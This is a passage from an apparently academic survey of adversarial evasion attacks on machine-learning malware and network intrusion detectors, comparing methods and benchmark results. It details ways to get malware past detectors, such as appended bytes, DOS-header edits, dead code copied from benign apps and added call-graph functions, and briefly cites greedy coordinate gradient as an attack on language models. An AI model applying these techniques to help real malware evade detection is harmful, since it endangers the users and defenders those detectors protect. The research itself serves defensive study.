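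Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. In their scheme, the fast gradient sign method keeps the sign of every entry of the gradient, while a saliency attack keeps only the sign of the largest. Computing the derivatives of all the outputs can take a lot of computation, they note, because the amount grows with the number of features times the number of classes, but this hardly matters when there are only two classes.

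### Programs that can only gain features

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, tried both approaches on Windows programs. Their detector was a neural network with 22,761 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a program calls a certain system function. The attacker could add calls but not remove any. For a malicious vector $x$ with $m$ features, the permitted versions are

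$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m : x \wedge \bar{x} = x\}$$

where $\wedge$ is AND, applied feature by feature. With three features, (1, 0, 0) may stay as it is or become (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1), whereas (0, 1, 1) can only become (1, 1, 1). Each absent feature doubles the number of versions, so nobody can try them all.

Two of their attacks take 50 steps of size 0.02 along the sign of the gradient, as on images, and then round:

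$$\bar{x}_j = \mathbf{1}\{x_j^{50} > \alpha_j\} \vee x_j$$

The first term is 1 if the feature ended above the threshold $\alpha_j$. The OR ($\vee$) restores any original call that the steps removed. One version uses the same threshold for every feature, and the other draws a random threshold for each.

The researchers' other two attacks move directly from one valid vector to another. At each step, bit gradient ascent flips every feature whose derivative is at least the root mean square of all the derivatives. Bit coordinate ascent flips only the one with the most promising derivative. For comparison, the researchers included an earlier method by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, which increases the network's output for "benign" instead of the loss.

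They then hardened the detector by adversarial training, using a different attack for each model. The table gives the percentage of malicious test vectors that each model classified as benign.

| Model trained on | Unaltered | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Bit gradient ascent | Bit coordinate ascent | Grosse's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
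| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Bit gradient ascent | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse's method | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Before hardening, four of the five attacks got nearly everything past the detector. Bit coordinate ascent did much worse, possibly because its published formula picks the best flip among all features, including removing calls that the program already makes. If a removal looks best, the attack makes it, the OR restores the call, and the next step starts from the same vector and makes the same choice. On the five-feature detector of the previous section, removing feature 1 would lower the score by 2.0, more than the 1.8 from adding feature 4, so the attack would repeat the forbidden removal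 at every step. An attack that considered only additions would add features 4, 5 and 3 and reach a score of −1.0.

The training statistics are consistent with this explanation. Training with bit coordinate ascent produced hardly more distinct malicious vectors than ordinary training, while random rounding produced about four times as many. The model trained with random rounding was also the most robust, though it wrongly flagged 11.8% of benign programs, up from 8.2%.

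The rates count altered vectors, on the assumption that adding calls to a program doesn't break it. They also depend on the attacks available in 2018. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later built an attack specifically for yes-or-no features. It minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changed features, $\sum_i \delta_i^2/(\delta_i^2+\sigma)$, in which each term is close to 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for one that has clearly changed. The attack succeeded in 99.45% of cases against an Android detector hardened with the random-rounding method, when it could change any number of features.

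### Swapping bytes and words

An attacker who wants to replace a byte or a character has to choose both a position and a new value. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the current character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the loss changes by approximately

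$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

One forward pass through the network, which computes its output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, are enough to estimate the effect of every single-character swap. For a text of 1,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, testing each swap exactly would take 99,000 forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character. By changing up to 10% of the characters, they fooled it in more than 90% of cases, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Replacing whole words was much harder. When a replacement had to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech, they found adversarial examples for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The gradient was as easy to compute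 as before, but few of the swaps ranked highly by it met these requirements.

The estimate is also unreliable because the gradient describes small changes, and swapping one byte for another can change the embedding by a large amount. Suppose a detector reads a single byte, its embedding table assigns that byte one number $e$, and the malware score is $(1-e)^2$. The current byte has $e = 0$, so the score is 1 and the slope is −2. For two possible replacements, with $e = 0.5$ and $e = 3$, the gradient predicts score changes of −1 and −6. The actual changes are −0.75 and +3, so the replacement that looked better raises the malware score.

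Greedy coordinate gradient, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to attack language models through their input text, deals with this by testing candidate replacements. It uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position, runs a sample of them through the model, keeps the one with the best actual loss and repeats the process. In the one-byte example, a shortlist of two would be enough for the attacker to find the right replacement. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that the shortlist assumes the gradient for a replacement predicts the effect of swapping it in. If that were false, the attacker would only be choosing among random candidates.

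Most of the computation in greedy coordinate gradient goes into testing candidate changes. According to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), one forward and one backward pass are enough to generate the candidates, but each candidate then needs its own forward pass. The method suits detectors that read raw bytes, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used it to keep the number of altered bytes low.

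*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that for yes-or-no features, a shortlist of two values contains both 0 and 1, so the gradient's ranking has no effect. The study therefore shortlisted one value per position and tested a flip wherever that value differed from the current one.

### Repairing dependent features

The methods so far ensure that each feature has a permitted value, but features can also depend on one another. In network flow data, the total number of bytes $T$ must equal the number of packets $n$ times their mean size $m$. Suppose a detector computes the score

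$$h = 1.5 + 0.002\,T - 0.03\,m$$

and a malicious flow has 10 packets with a mean of 100 bytes, so $T = 1000$ and $h = 0.5$. The gradient favours a lower total and a higher mean. A step to $T = 900$ and $m = 130$ gives −0.6, which evades the detector, but ten packets with a mean of 130 bytes contain 1,300 bytes. Repair means recomputing the dependent feature. With $T = 1300$ the score is 0.2, and the detector catches the flow. Changing the packet count instead would not help, because 900 bytes at a mean of 130 would require 6.9 packets.

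The attacker can do better by accounting for the dependence before choosing a direction. Substituting $T = nm$ gives a derivative of $0.002n - 0.03$ with respect to the mean size. With 10 packets this is −0.01, so larger packets still lower the score, and a mean of 151 bytes brings it just below zero. With 20 packets it is +0.01, so larger packets make the flow more suspicious. In that case, an attack that followed the original gradient and repaired the total after each step would keep raising the score.

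*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 attacks on tabular data, where each object is a row of named features. Some, including FENCE, which researchers have also applied to network traffic, change a feature together with the features that depend on it. Others add a penalty to the loss for each rule the example breaks, and the penalty grows with the size of the violation. The example can still break rules despite the penalty, so *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses an attack that also repairs the example at every step. Rounding during these repairs must also keep the example within the perturbation budget, so *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) rounds whole-number features back towards their original values. For example, a count that has moved from 10 to 12.7 becomes 12, not 13.

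Writing the rules by hand takes expertise. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically from the training data. Its attack first takes gradient steps scaled to each feature's range, and it rounds counts and switches categories outright. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical rules, then changes as few features as possible to make the example comply.

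Repair made ordinary image attacks much more successful. On phishing data, with rules extracted by an older method, a projected gradient attack produced examples that both fooled the model and obeyed the rules in 3.3% of cases without repair and 67.1% with it. The attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 77.7% without repair and 87.6% with it, so most of its advantage came from the steps suited to each feature.

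A repaired example obeys the listed rules, but the list can be wrong. On a set of bank records, the researchers' preferred rules accepted 88.3% of genuine records, but also 24.9% of records in which the researchers had deliberately broken a known rule. The researchers also tried to turn their vectors into working pages by editing 11 real phishing pages by hand. At best they succeeded with about 55% of the pages, and using the extracted rules did not improve on simply changing few features. The rules had missed subtle dependencies between proportions of links.

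### Search without gradients

An attacker can avoid repair by searching only among changes known to keep the object valid. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, keep the image attack's objective of raising the loss with a change of limited size. Like Cortellazzi and colleagues, they manipulate the object itself. Each manipulation has adjustable settings, such as the angle when rotating an image. An optimiser can tune these settings without a gradient if it can query the detector.

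A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate settings. In each round it scores them all, keeps the best, combines them in pairs and makes some random changes. On the five-feature detector, adding features 3 and 4 gives a score of 0.2 and adding features 4 and 5 gives 0.0. The detector catches both versions, but a combination that takes feature 3 from the first and features 4 and 5 from the second scores −1.0 and evades it. With three features to add, the attacker could try all eight combinations, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

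This works because the detector returns its score. If it returned only the label "malware" for both candidates, the algorithm would have no basis for keeping either. The algorithm can also score candidates on other goals, and some genetic attacks penalise candidates that break rules. Demetrio and colleagues describe an attack on malware detectors that uses fewer queries by selecting pieces of content from benign files instead of optimising every added byte.

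In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards which changes to make. A reward of 1 for evading the detector and 0 otherwise is enough, so the agent can learn from the detector's verdicts alone. These rewards don't show how close a failed attempt came to evading detection. One agent that learned sequences of changes to malware needed thousands of queries for training and later attacks. Its changes could also break the malware, so each version needed a test run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to check that it still worked.

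Bandit methods choose repeatedly among a fixed set of changes, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A common rule is to try next whichever change has the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average gain from change $i$, $n_i$ is how often the attacker has tried it, $t$ is the total number of trials and $c$ controls how much to explore. Suppose that after 20 trials one change has lowered the score by 0.30 on average over 16 trials, and another by 0.20 over 4. With $c = 0.5$ their values are 0.52 and 0.63, so the attacker tries the second one again. A bandit can also use gradients. FEAT, one of the attacks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, ranks the features by gradient and leaves the choice of changes to a bandit.

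### What is left of the image method

| Method | What the attacker needs | Cost | What it guarantees | What it keeps from image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The model's parameters | One gradient per step, plus any checks while rounding | Each feature is 0 or 1 | The whole attack, with an extra step at the end |
| Saliency | The model's parameters | One set of derivatives per change | Permitted values, if each change is a full flip | The ranking of features |
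| Greedy coordinate gradient | The model's parameters | One gradient per swap, plus one query per candidate | A real sequence of bytes or words, not its function | A shortlist |
| Repair | The parameters and a list of rules | One gradient and one repair per step | The listed rules hold | The direction of each step |
| Genetic search | Scores | Population size times number of rounds | Whatever the manipulations ensure | The objective |
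| Reinforcement learning | Verdicts | Often thousands of queries | Whatever the manipulations ensure | The objective |
| Bandits | Scores or verdicts | One query per trial | Whatever the manipulations ensure | The objective |

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 gradient attacks in their review were adapted from image methods, and concluded that small changes to existing attacks might often be enough. However, of the 53 papers they reviewed, 44 considered whether the altered data were feasible but only 6 considered whether the data kept their meaning. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) found that almost no earlier attack on such data handled relations between features.

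The gradient is usually worth using when the attacker has the model. In tests by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, every attack that used gradients evaded the undefended network every time, while the one attack without them, which made malware vectors resemble benign ones, did not always succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that their gradient attack produced more valid evasions than a genetic algorithm on all three of their datasets. On a different type of network, the genetic algorithm did better on two of the three when neither attack had access to the extracted rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* first runs gradient attacks, which take less compute, and then uses genetic search only on the examples where they fail.

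Some malware detectors are collections of decision trees, whose output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide an attack. An attacker can still query such a detector or use a transfer attack. Demetrio and colleagues caution that a transfer attack needs a substitute that is smooth and closely approximates the target, which is not always easy to build.

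## Laboratory experiments on malware detectors

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, were among the first to apply an attack developed on images to a malware detector. They knew of no mature public detector that used a neural network, so they trained their own on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps. The network received 545,333 yes-or-no features per app, such as permissions, components and network addresses, of which a malicious app has about 60 on average.

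The attack used the saliency method for yes-or-no features and could add at most 20 features per app. It added only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, because adding one takes a single line and doesn't change the app's code. The network then classified as benign between 35% and 84% of the malware it had previously detected, depending on its size and the share of malware in its training batches. The published version, *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection* (2017), reports 63%.

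Grosse and colleagues altered feature vectors and argued that the corresponding apps would still work. This is plausible for manifest entries, but Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues objected in the original version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) that a defender can find and remove permissions that no code uses. As a defence, Grosse and colleagues tried training the detector on manifest features alone, but the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99% because the attacker could now add any feature the detector used.

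### Raw bytes

Other early experiments attacked MalConv, a neural network that Edward Raff and colleagues published in 2017. It reads up to two million bytes of a Windows program and needs no hand-made features. MalConv turns each byte into eight numbers and applies 128 filters to successive windows of 500 bytes. It keeps only the strongest response of each filter, wherever in the file it occurs, so at most 128 windows influence the classification.

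In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues used gradients to choose 10,000 bytes to append to each of 200 malicious programs. About 60% of the programs evaded the neural network used as the detector, although the added bytes made up less than 1% of its input. Random bytes had little effect. The researchers assumed that the altered files would work because Windows does not load bytes beyond the end of the program proper, but they reported no test runs. The same year, Felix Kreuk and colleagues reached a 99% evasion rate by placing small blocks of bytes in unused parts of the file or at its end. According to *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), they too asserted without further justification that the programs kept their function.

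Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, suspected that small training sets had distorted these results. They compared three versions of MalConv, trained on about 8,600, 900,000 and 12.5 million programs, and attacked 400 malicious programs with a one-step method based on the fast gradient sign method. With 10,000 appended bytes, the attack succeeded in 1%, 33% and 71% of cases, respectively. The researchers' explanation is that the network with the most training data had learned more about sequences of bytes, which made a single gradient more useful to the attacker. The version trained on the fewest programs had overfitted and classified only 73% of a large test set correctly.

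Their reimplementation of the attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues never succeeded. It differed from the original in how it padded short files, and some of the appended bytes kept cycling through the same values. Attacks also almost never transferred between models. In each experiment, at most 2 of the altered files that fooled one version of MalConv fooled another, whereas one-step attacks on images often transfer. An early success rate on malware may therefore depend as much on the training set and the details of the attack as on the type of detector.

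Suciu and colleagues found a weakness in MalConv's design. Suppose one of its filters counts towards "benign", and the filter's strongest response to a malicious program is 0.3. If the attacker appends a window that produces a response of 0.9, the network uses 0.9 and discards the 0.3. The new window's position after the end of the program doesn't matter, because the network does not record where a response came from. The appended bytes can't weaken the filters' responses to the malicious code, but enough of them can outweigh those responses.

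MalConv had also learned to rely on bytes that don't affect how a program runs. Every Windows program begins with a DOS header, a leftover from an older operating system, and Windows ignores nearly all of it. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), changing 58 bytes of this header got 52 of 60 malicious programs past MalConv.

### Working Android apps at scale

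Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could produce real, installable apps in large numbers. They collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and attacked two detectors with full knowledge of both. The first was DREBIN's classifier, a linear support vector machine. It adds up a weight for each feature present, much like the five-feature detector described earlier. The second, Sec-SVM, is a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

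The attack copied pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones. Each piece contained a feature typical of benign apps and everything the code needed to be valid. The added code never ran, so it could not interfere with the malware, but the researchers designed it so that a program analyser could not easily recognise it as dead code.

The supporting code also added side-effect features. To estimate them, the researchers inserted each piece into a nearly empty app and recorded all the features that appeared. They discarded pieces that had been chosen for a benign feature but brought in so many suspicious ones that they raised the malware score overall. For each malicious app, the attack then ranked the remaining pieces by their total effect, leaving out features the app already had. The attack used the gradient to determine which features were worth adding, but it chose among pieces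 of real code.

The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the researchers' tool managed to alter. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the tool crashed. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which shows that the apps were not fundamentally broken but does not test every function.

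Evading Sec-SVM required more added features, but adding them took the attacker little effort, and the altered apps were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded the ordinary detector. Hardening also made the detector worse at catching unaltered malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Sec-SVM caught 4,108 and missed 31%, while the ordinary detector caught 5,330 and missed 10%.

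### Thirty detectors under the same conditions

These studies used different data, detectors and limits on the attacker, so their success rates cannot be ranked. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues addressed this in *EXE-Bench*, a benchmark published in July 2026. They trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data, drawn from 749,986 programs dating from 2017 or earlier.

The researchers chose 5,000 unpacked programs from the test set for the attacks. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its code appears only when it runs, and altering a packed file can corrupt it. The black-box attacks used the detector's outputs to guide a genetic search of at most 500 queries. They made three kinds of change: rewriting the DOS header, inserting a block of up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, and adding sections filled with data from benign programs, which could total megabytes. The researchers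 also tested every altered file on all the other detectors.

The robustness score is the area under a curve showing the share of altered malware a detector still catches as the number of changed bytes grows. A detector that catches everything scores 1. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Its maximum is also 1.

| Detector | What it reads | F1, test set | F1, programs from 2019 to 2022 | Robustness |
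|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Engineered features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | First 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | The program as a greyscale picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| AvastStyleConv | First 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

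The boosted trees were the most robust. This model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It uses features such as a file's headers, the system functions it imports, and statistics of its bytes and text strings. MalConv was just as accurate on the test set but far easier to evade.

ResNet18 is an image classifier, used here to detect malware from a program's bytes arranged as an image of 256 by 256 pixels. It was nearly as accurate as the best detectors on unaltered files, but even the header change and the small inserted block were enough to evade it. Ponte and colleagues explain that cutting a program into rows places unrelated bytes next to each other, so analysing neighbouring pixels, which helps the network classify photographs, does not help it detect malware. They advise against using such detectors at all.

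The robustness scores depend heavily on large changes. If the largest alteration is five million bytes, all changes of up to 4,096 bytes occupy less than 0.1% of the curve's width. A detector could miss most of the small changes and still score well, as long as injecting megabytes had no further effect. This matters for BBDnn, which reads only the first 100 KB. Ponte and colleagues suspect that much of the injected content fell outside that window, in which case the network resisted the attack because it never processed that content. The curves partly support this, since BBDnn overtakes the trees only after an attack has added a few megabytes.

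The other 24 detectors were certified variants of the four raw-byte networks, six for each network. Each classifies many randomly altered copies of a file, or many pieces of it, and takes a majority vote.

| Network | Robustness without certification | Best certified variant | Worst certified variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
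| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Certification lowered the scores of the two more robust networks and mostly raised those of the other two, though not by much. Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker wins the vote by injecting enough benign content to fill many of the pieces. This does not contradict the certificates, which cover only changes up to a stated size.

The certified detectors also had an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers tested them only on files prepared against other detectors. A direct attack would probably lower their scores further. The researchers tuned the other detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of benign files, but did not do this for the certified ones. The robustness score counts only malware caught, so a detector that flagged every program would score 1. The variant of BBDnn with a robustness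 score of 0.62 had an F1 score of only 0.67 on the ordinary test set, whereas labelling every program in that set as malware would have given about 0.70.

The overall ranking gives equal weight to accuracy, stability over time, robustness and speed. The trees came first with 0.86, followed by BBDnn with 0.85. The best certified detector, a BBDnn that votes over fixed-size pieces, came third with 0.80. Variants that vote over randomly altered copies ranked near the bottom, largely because they need a hundred predictions per file.

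### Detectors built from several models

Commercial products combine several methods, but vendors keep the details secret. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) therefore built a comparable system, OBELISK. It first checks a file against 236 signatures, which are rules that match byte patterns of known malware. Boosted trees then classify the file by its features, and finally a neural network classifies it by its behaviour, as recorded in an emulator. In the standard version, a file counts as benign only if it passes all three stages or is on a list of known harmless programs.

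The researchers took 700 malicious programs, appended bytes to them or added sections from benign software, and counted an attack as successful if any resulting version evaded the system. Some of the simulated attackers knew nothing about OBELISK, while others had copies of the signatures, the trees or both. None attacked the behaviour model.

The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. This was partly because data copied from harmless software to disguise the malware sometimes matched a signature. On the ordinary test set, the signatures correctly identified about 13% of the files. Slightly less than half of that set was malware, so the signatures probably recognised somewhat more than a quarter of the malware. Attackers who knew the signatures therefore seem to have lost roughly the programs that would have been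 caught without the disguise.

Ponte and colleagues compared 37 configurations, most of which save time by stopping early when the trees classify a file with high confidence. With the widest setting, any file that the trees score below a 3.7% probability of malware passes as benign without being run in the emulator, so an attacker only has to push the score below that threshold. The standard version sends every file that the trees classify as benign to the emulator. It was the most robust against nearly all the attackers, but it took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others.

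The behaviour model helped only when trained on all the available data. A version trained on the 3,373 files the trees were least certain about stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Appended bytes and unused sections should not change a program's behaviour, so this stage can catch only malware that it would have recognised without these changes. The attacks still slowed the system down, because more malware reached the emulator.

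A system of this kind can be harder to evade than tests of a single model suggest, since a stage that the researcher left out may detect the attack. But Ponte and colleagues treat OBELISK's robustness figures as upper bounds, because the simulated attackers prepared their files against parts of the system, or against a substitute, and then tried them on the whole. The attackers did not search with queries to the complete system because each query would have meant waiting for the emulator.

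### Attacks on call graphs

Some newer detectors examine a program's function call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and ignore most individual bytes. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds functions to a finished Windows program. These functions run but have no effect, so the graph gains new points and connections while the malware behaves as before. The attacker needs only the malware probability that the detector returns, not a gradient.

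The researchers tested the attack on malware from 2025 and on three detectors, MalConv, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN. MalGraph combines the call graph with the structure inside each function, while SAFE+GNN uses the call graph alone. The table shows the results of the simplest search method at two settings, which allow false alarms on 0.1% and 1% of benign files. The detectors are stricter at the 1% setting.

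| Detector | Evasion at 0.1% false alarms | Evasion at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 100% | 98.3% |
| MalGraph | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| SAFE+GNN | 97.4% | 85.0% |

SAFE+GNN represents each function as a list of numbers and averages these lists over the whole program. Suppose a program has 500 functions, and one of the numbers averages 0.8. Adding three functions with a value of 0 lowers the average only to 0.795, but adding 3,000 lowers it to 0.11. Consistent with this, the attack did badly on SAFE+GNN when it added one to three functions at each altered call, and it needed about 3,000 to reach the rates in the table. One to three were enough for the other two detectors.

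An earlier attack, which changed only the structure inside functions, had evaded SAFE+GNN less than 2% of the time. When the researchers removed only the extra functions from their own attack, its success rate against SAFE+GNN fell from 97.4% to 0.9%, while against MalConv it hardly changed. A detector can appear robust simply because no one has yet altered the features it uses, and this applies to the boosted trees in *EXE-Bench* as well.

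Defenders can look for traces of the attack. One simple rule flags a program if its code outside the main section consists only of functions that call nothing else. It caught 99.9% of the altered files and wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign ones. When the researchers made the added functions call each other, the rule caught only 10.5% of the altered files. This change also made the attack less successful, most clearly against SAFE+GNN at the stricter setting, where evasion fell from 85.0% to 50.7%.

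### Deep learning, raw bytes or design?

Detectors that don't use deep learning can also be evaded. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a linear detector, and every app that their tool could alter evaded it.

The case against raw bytes is stronger but incomplete. Most raw-byte networks in *EXE-Bench* did badly, and MalConv's reliance on the DOS header shows what can happen when a network is trained without guidance on which bytes matter. But BBDnn also reads raw bytes and came close to the trees, though its small window may or may not be the reason. AvastStyleConv was a poor detector even before the attacks, so its score of 0.01 is weak evidence about raw bytes in general. *EXE-Bench* also included only one detector with engineered features. The networks of Grosse and colleagues and of Al-Dujaili and colleagues used engineered features too, and they failed against attackers who had the model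 and could add features. SAFE+GNN uses a program's structure instead of its bytes and did no better once an attack changed that structure.

A more convincing explanation is that all these detectors give weight to content that an attacker can add without disturbing the malware. MalConv keeps only the strongest response, wherever it comes from. SAFE+GNN includes functions that do nothing in its average, some certified detectors count votes from pieces of injected data, and DREBIN's classifier lowers its malware score for benign code that never runs. Detectors that read raw bytes are more exposed because Windows files have so much room for unused content. Engineered features help if they describe things that are hard to fake, which may explain part of the boosted trees' lead.

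A detector whose score can only rise when features are added would be immune to attacks that rely on adding them. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an experiment with such detectors on Windows malware, where the detection rate fell by 13% on average and false alarms were frequent. They also point out that an attacker could instead insert a small amount of malicious code into a benign app.

### How far the experiments reach

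Nearly all these detectors use static analysis, meaning they classify a program without running it. OBELISK's behaviour model is the exception, but it was tested only against attacks aimed at earlier stages. Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for attacking behaviour models in the problem space, so the lack of successful attacks in their study is not evidence that such models are safe.

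The samples are also unusual. *EXE-Bench* attacked programs from 2017 or earlier and points out that this favours the detectors, which work best on programs from that period. Both *EXE-Bench* and *PhantomCall* removed packed files, although packing is common in real malware. Packing alone was not an effective substitute for adversarial examples in *PhantomCall*, where two ordinary packing and protection tools got at most 3.76% of the malware past MalConv and MalGraph. Pierazzi and colleagues also note that antivirus companies often treat packing itself as a sign of malware. Results on unpacked files may not carry over to packed ones, or vice versa.

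Most importantly, the experiments differ widely in how they checked that the altered programs still work.

| Experiment | Malware attacked | Grounds for believing that the altered versions work |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Feature vectors of Android apps | An added manifest entry leaves the code unchanged |
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues | 200 Windows programs | Windows does not load the appended bytes |
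| Suciu and colleagues | 400 Windows programs | The altered bytes lie after the end of the program or in unused gaps |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Up to 5,330 Android apps per detector | The added code never runs, and the apps start on an emulator |
| *EXE-Bench* | 5,000 Windows programs | The types of change are known to preserve function |
| OBELISK | 700 Windows programs | The types of change are known to preserve function |
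| *PhantomCall* | 559 to 3,662 Windows programs per test | Sandbox runs of up to 300 evasive versions per test |

In sandbox tests, the attack changed how some programs behaved, although the functions it added should have had no effect by construction. The researchers ran each original program twice and its altered version once, and compared the sequences of system calls. An altered version passed if it differed from the original by no more than two runs of an original normally differed from each other. Of 1,706 altered programs, 147 failed, often because the malware read data from a fixed position near the end of its own file and the attack had moved that data. Between 86% and 97% passed, depending on the detector and setting. If these shares hold for all the evasive files, the best success rates of 85% to 100% fall to roughly 82% to 91% for malware that both evades the detector and still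 works.

Even this check left out programs that made fewer than 20 system calls in the sandbox, and similar calls do not prove that a program still steals the right data or reaches its operator.

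## Laboratory experiments on network intrusion detectors

Most machine-learning detectors of network intrusions classify flow records, which are rows of data that each summarise one exchange between two machines. Zeek, a widely used monitoring program, logs when a connection started, the addresses and ports at both ends (a port number usually indicates a service, such as web or e-mail), how long the connection lasted, and how many packets and bytes went each way. One record in a public collection of botnet traffic describes a 444-second connection in which one machine sent 14 packets (707 bytes) and received 11 (671 bytes). Such records omit the packets' contents, so a detector that relies on them has to recognise malware from amounts and timing. Other detectors use statistics over many flows, for example the largest number of bytes sent to each port within a minute.

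### What an attacker can change in a flow

An attacker never edits the record itself, only the traffic from which the monitor computes it.

| Feature | Who determines it | A rule that ties it to other features |
|---|---|---|
| Packets and bytes sent | The sender | A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes |
| Duration | Mostly the sender, by pausing between packets | After a long silence, the monitor closes the record |
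| Packets and bytes received | The machine that answers | A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes |
| Protocol and service | The sender, within what the target offers | Some services run over only one protocol |
| Statistics over many flows | The sender and everyone else whose traffic counts | The mean lies between the minimum and the maximum |

The 14 packets in the example can hold at most 21,000 bytes. An attacker who wants the record to show 100,000 bytes must send at least 67 packets, which changes the packet count and probably the duration too. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* points out that attackers cannot control features of the target's replies. This limit matters less for malware that reports to its operator's server, because the attacker then controls both ends.

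### Network records compared with images

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, expected such rules to make intrusion detectors harder to fool than image classifiers. They tested this on two intrusion datasets and two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. The first intrusion dataset, NSL-KDD, is a revision of a 1999 collection and has 41 features and four types of attack. The second, UNSW-NB15, is more recent and has 48 features and nine types of attack. The researchers trained small neural networks, which correctly classified 77% of the NSL-KDD records, 75% of the UNSW-NB15 records, 98% of the digits and 82% of the traffic signs.

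The first attack used saliency-based selection, modified so that each step could either raise or lower a feature. It allowed a feature to occur with a transport protocol, the basic method by which two machines exchange packets, only if at least one training record combined the two. For example, the attack might change the service in a record from TFTP, which uses the protocol UDP, to FTP, which uses TCP. It then also changed the protocol to TCP and set to zero every feature that TCP records do not have.

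The success rate exceeded 95% on network records and images alike. On one of the NSL-KDD models, the attack got 99% to 100% of the records in each attack class labelled benign, and it changed only about four of the model's 123 inputs on average. (Categories such as the service take up several inputs each.)

The second attack applied the same few changes to every record. To choose them, the researchers counted which features the first attack had changed most often, and in which direction, and used the most common changes. Changing three features was sometimes enough to make the detector misclassify more than 80% of the test records.

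Both attacks also transferred between models. The researchers trained five networks on separate fifths of the data, plus four other kinds of model, including decision trees. Transfer rates reached 93% for the first attack and 100% for the second. Between networks trained on intrusion data, they averaged 73% and 97%. The first attack transferred much less well on the datasets with more features, so the network data were more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the images were.

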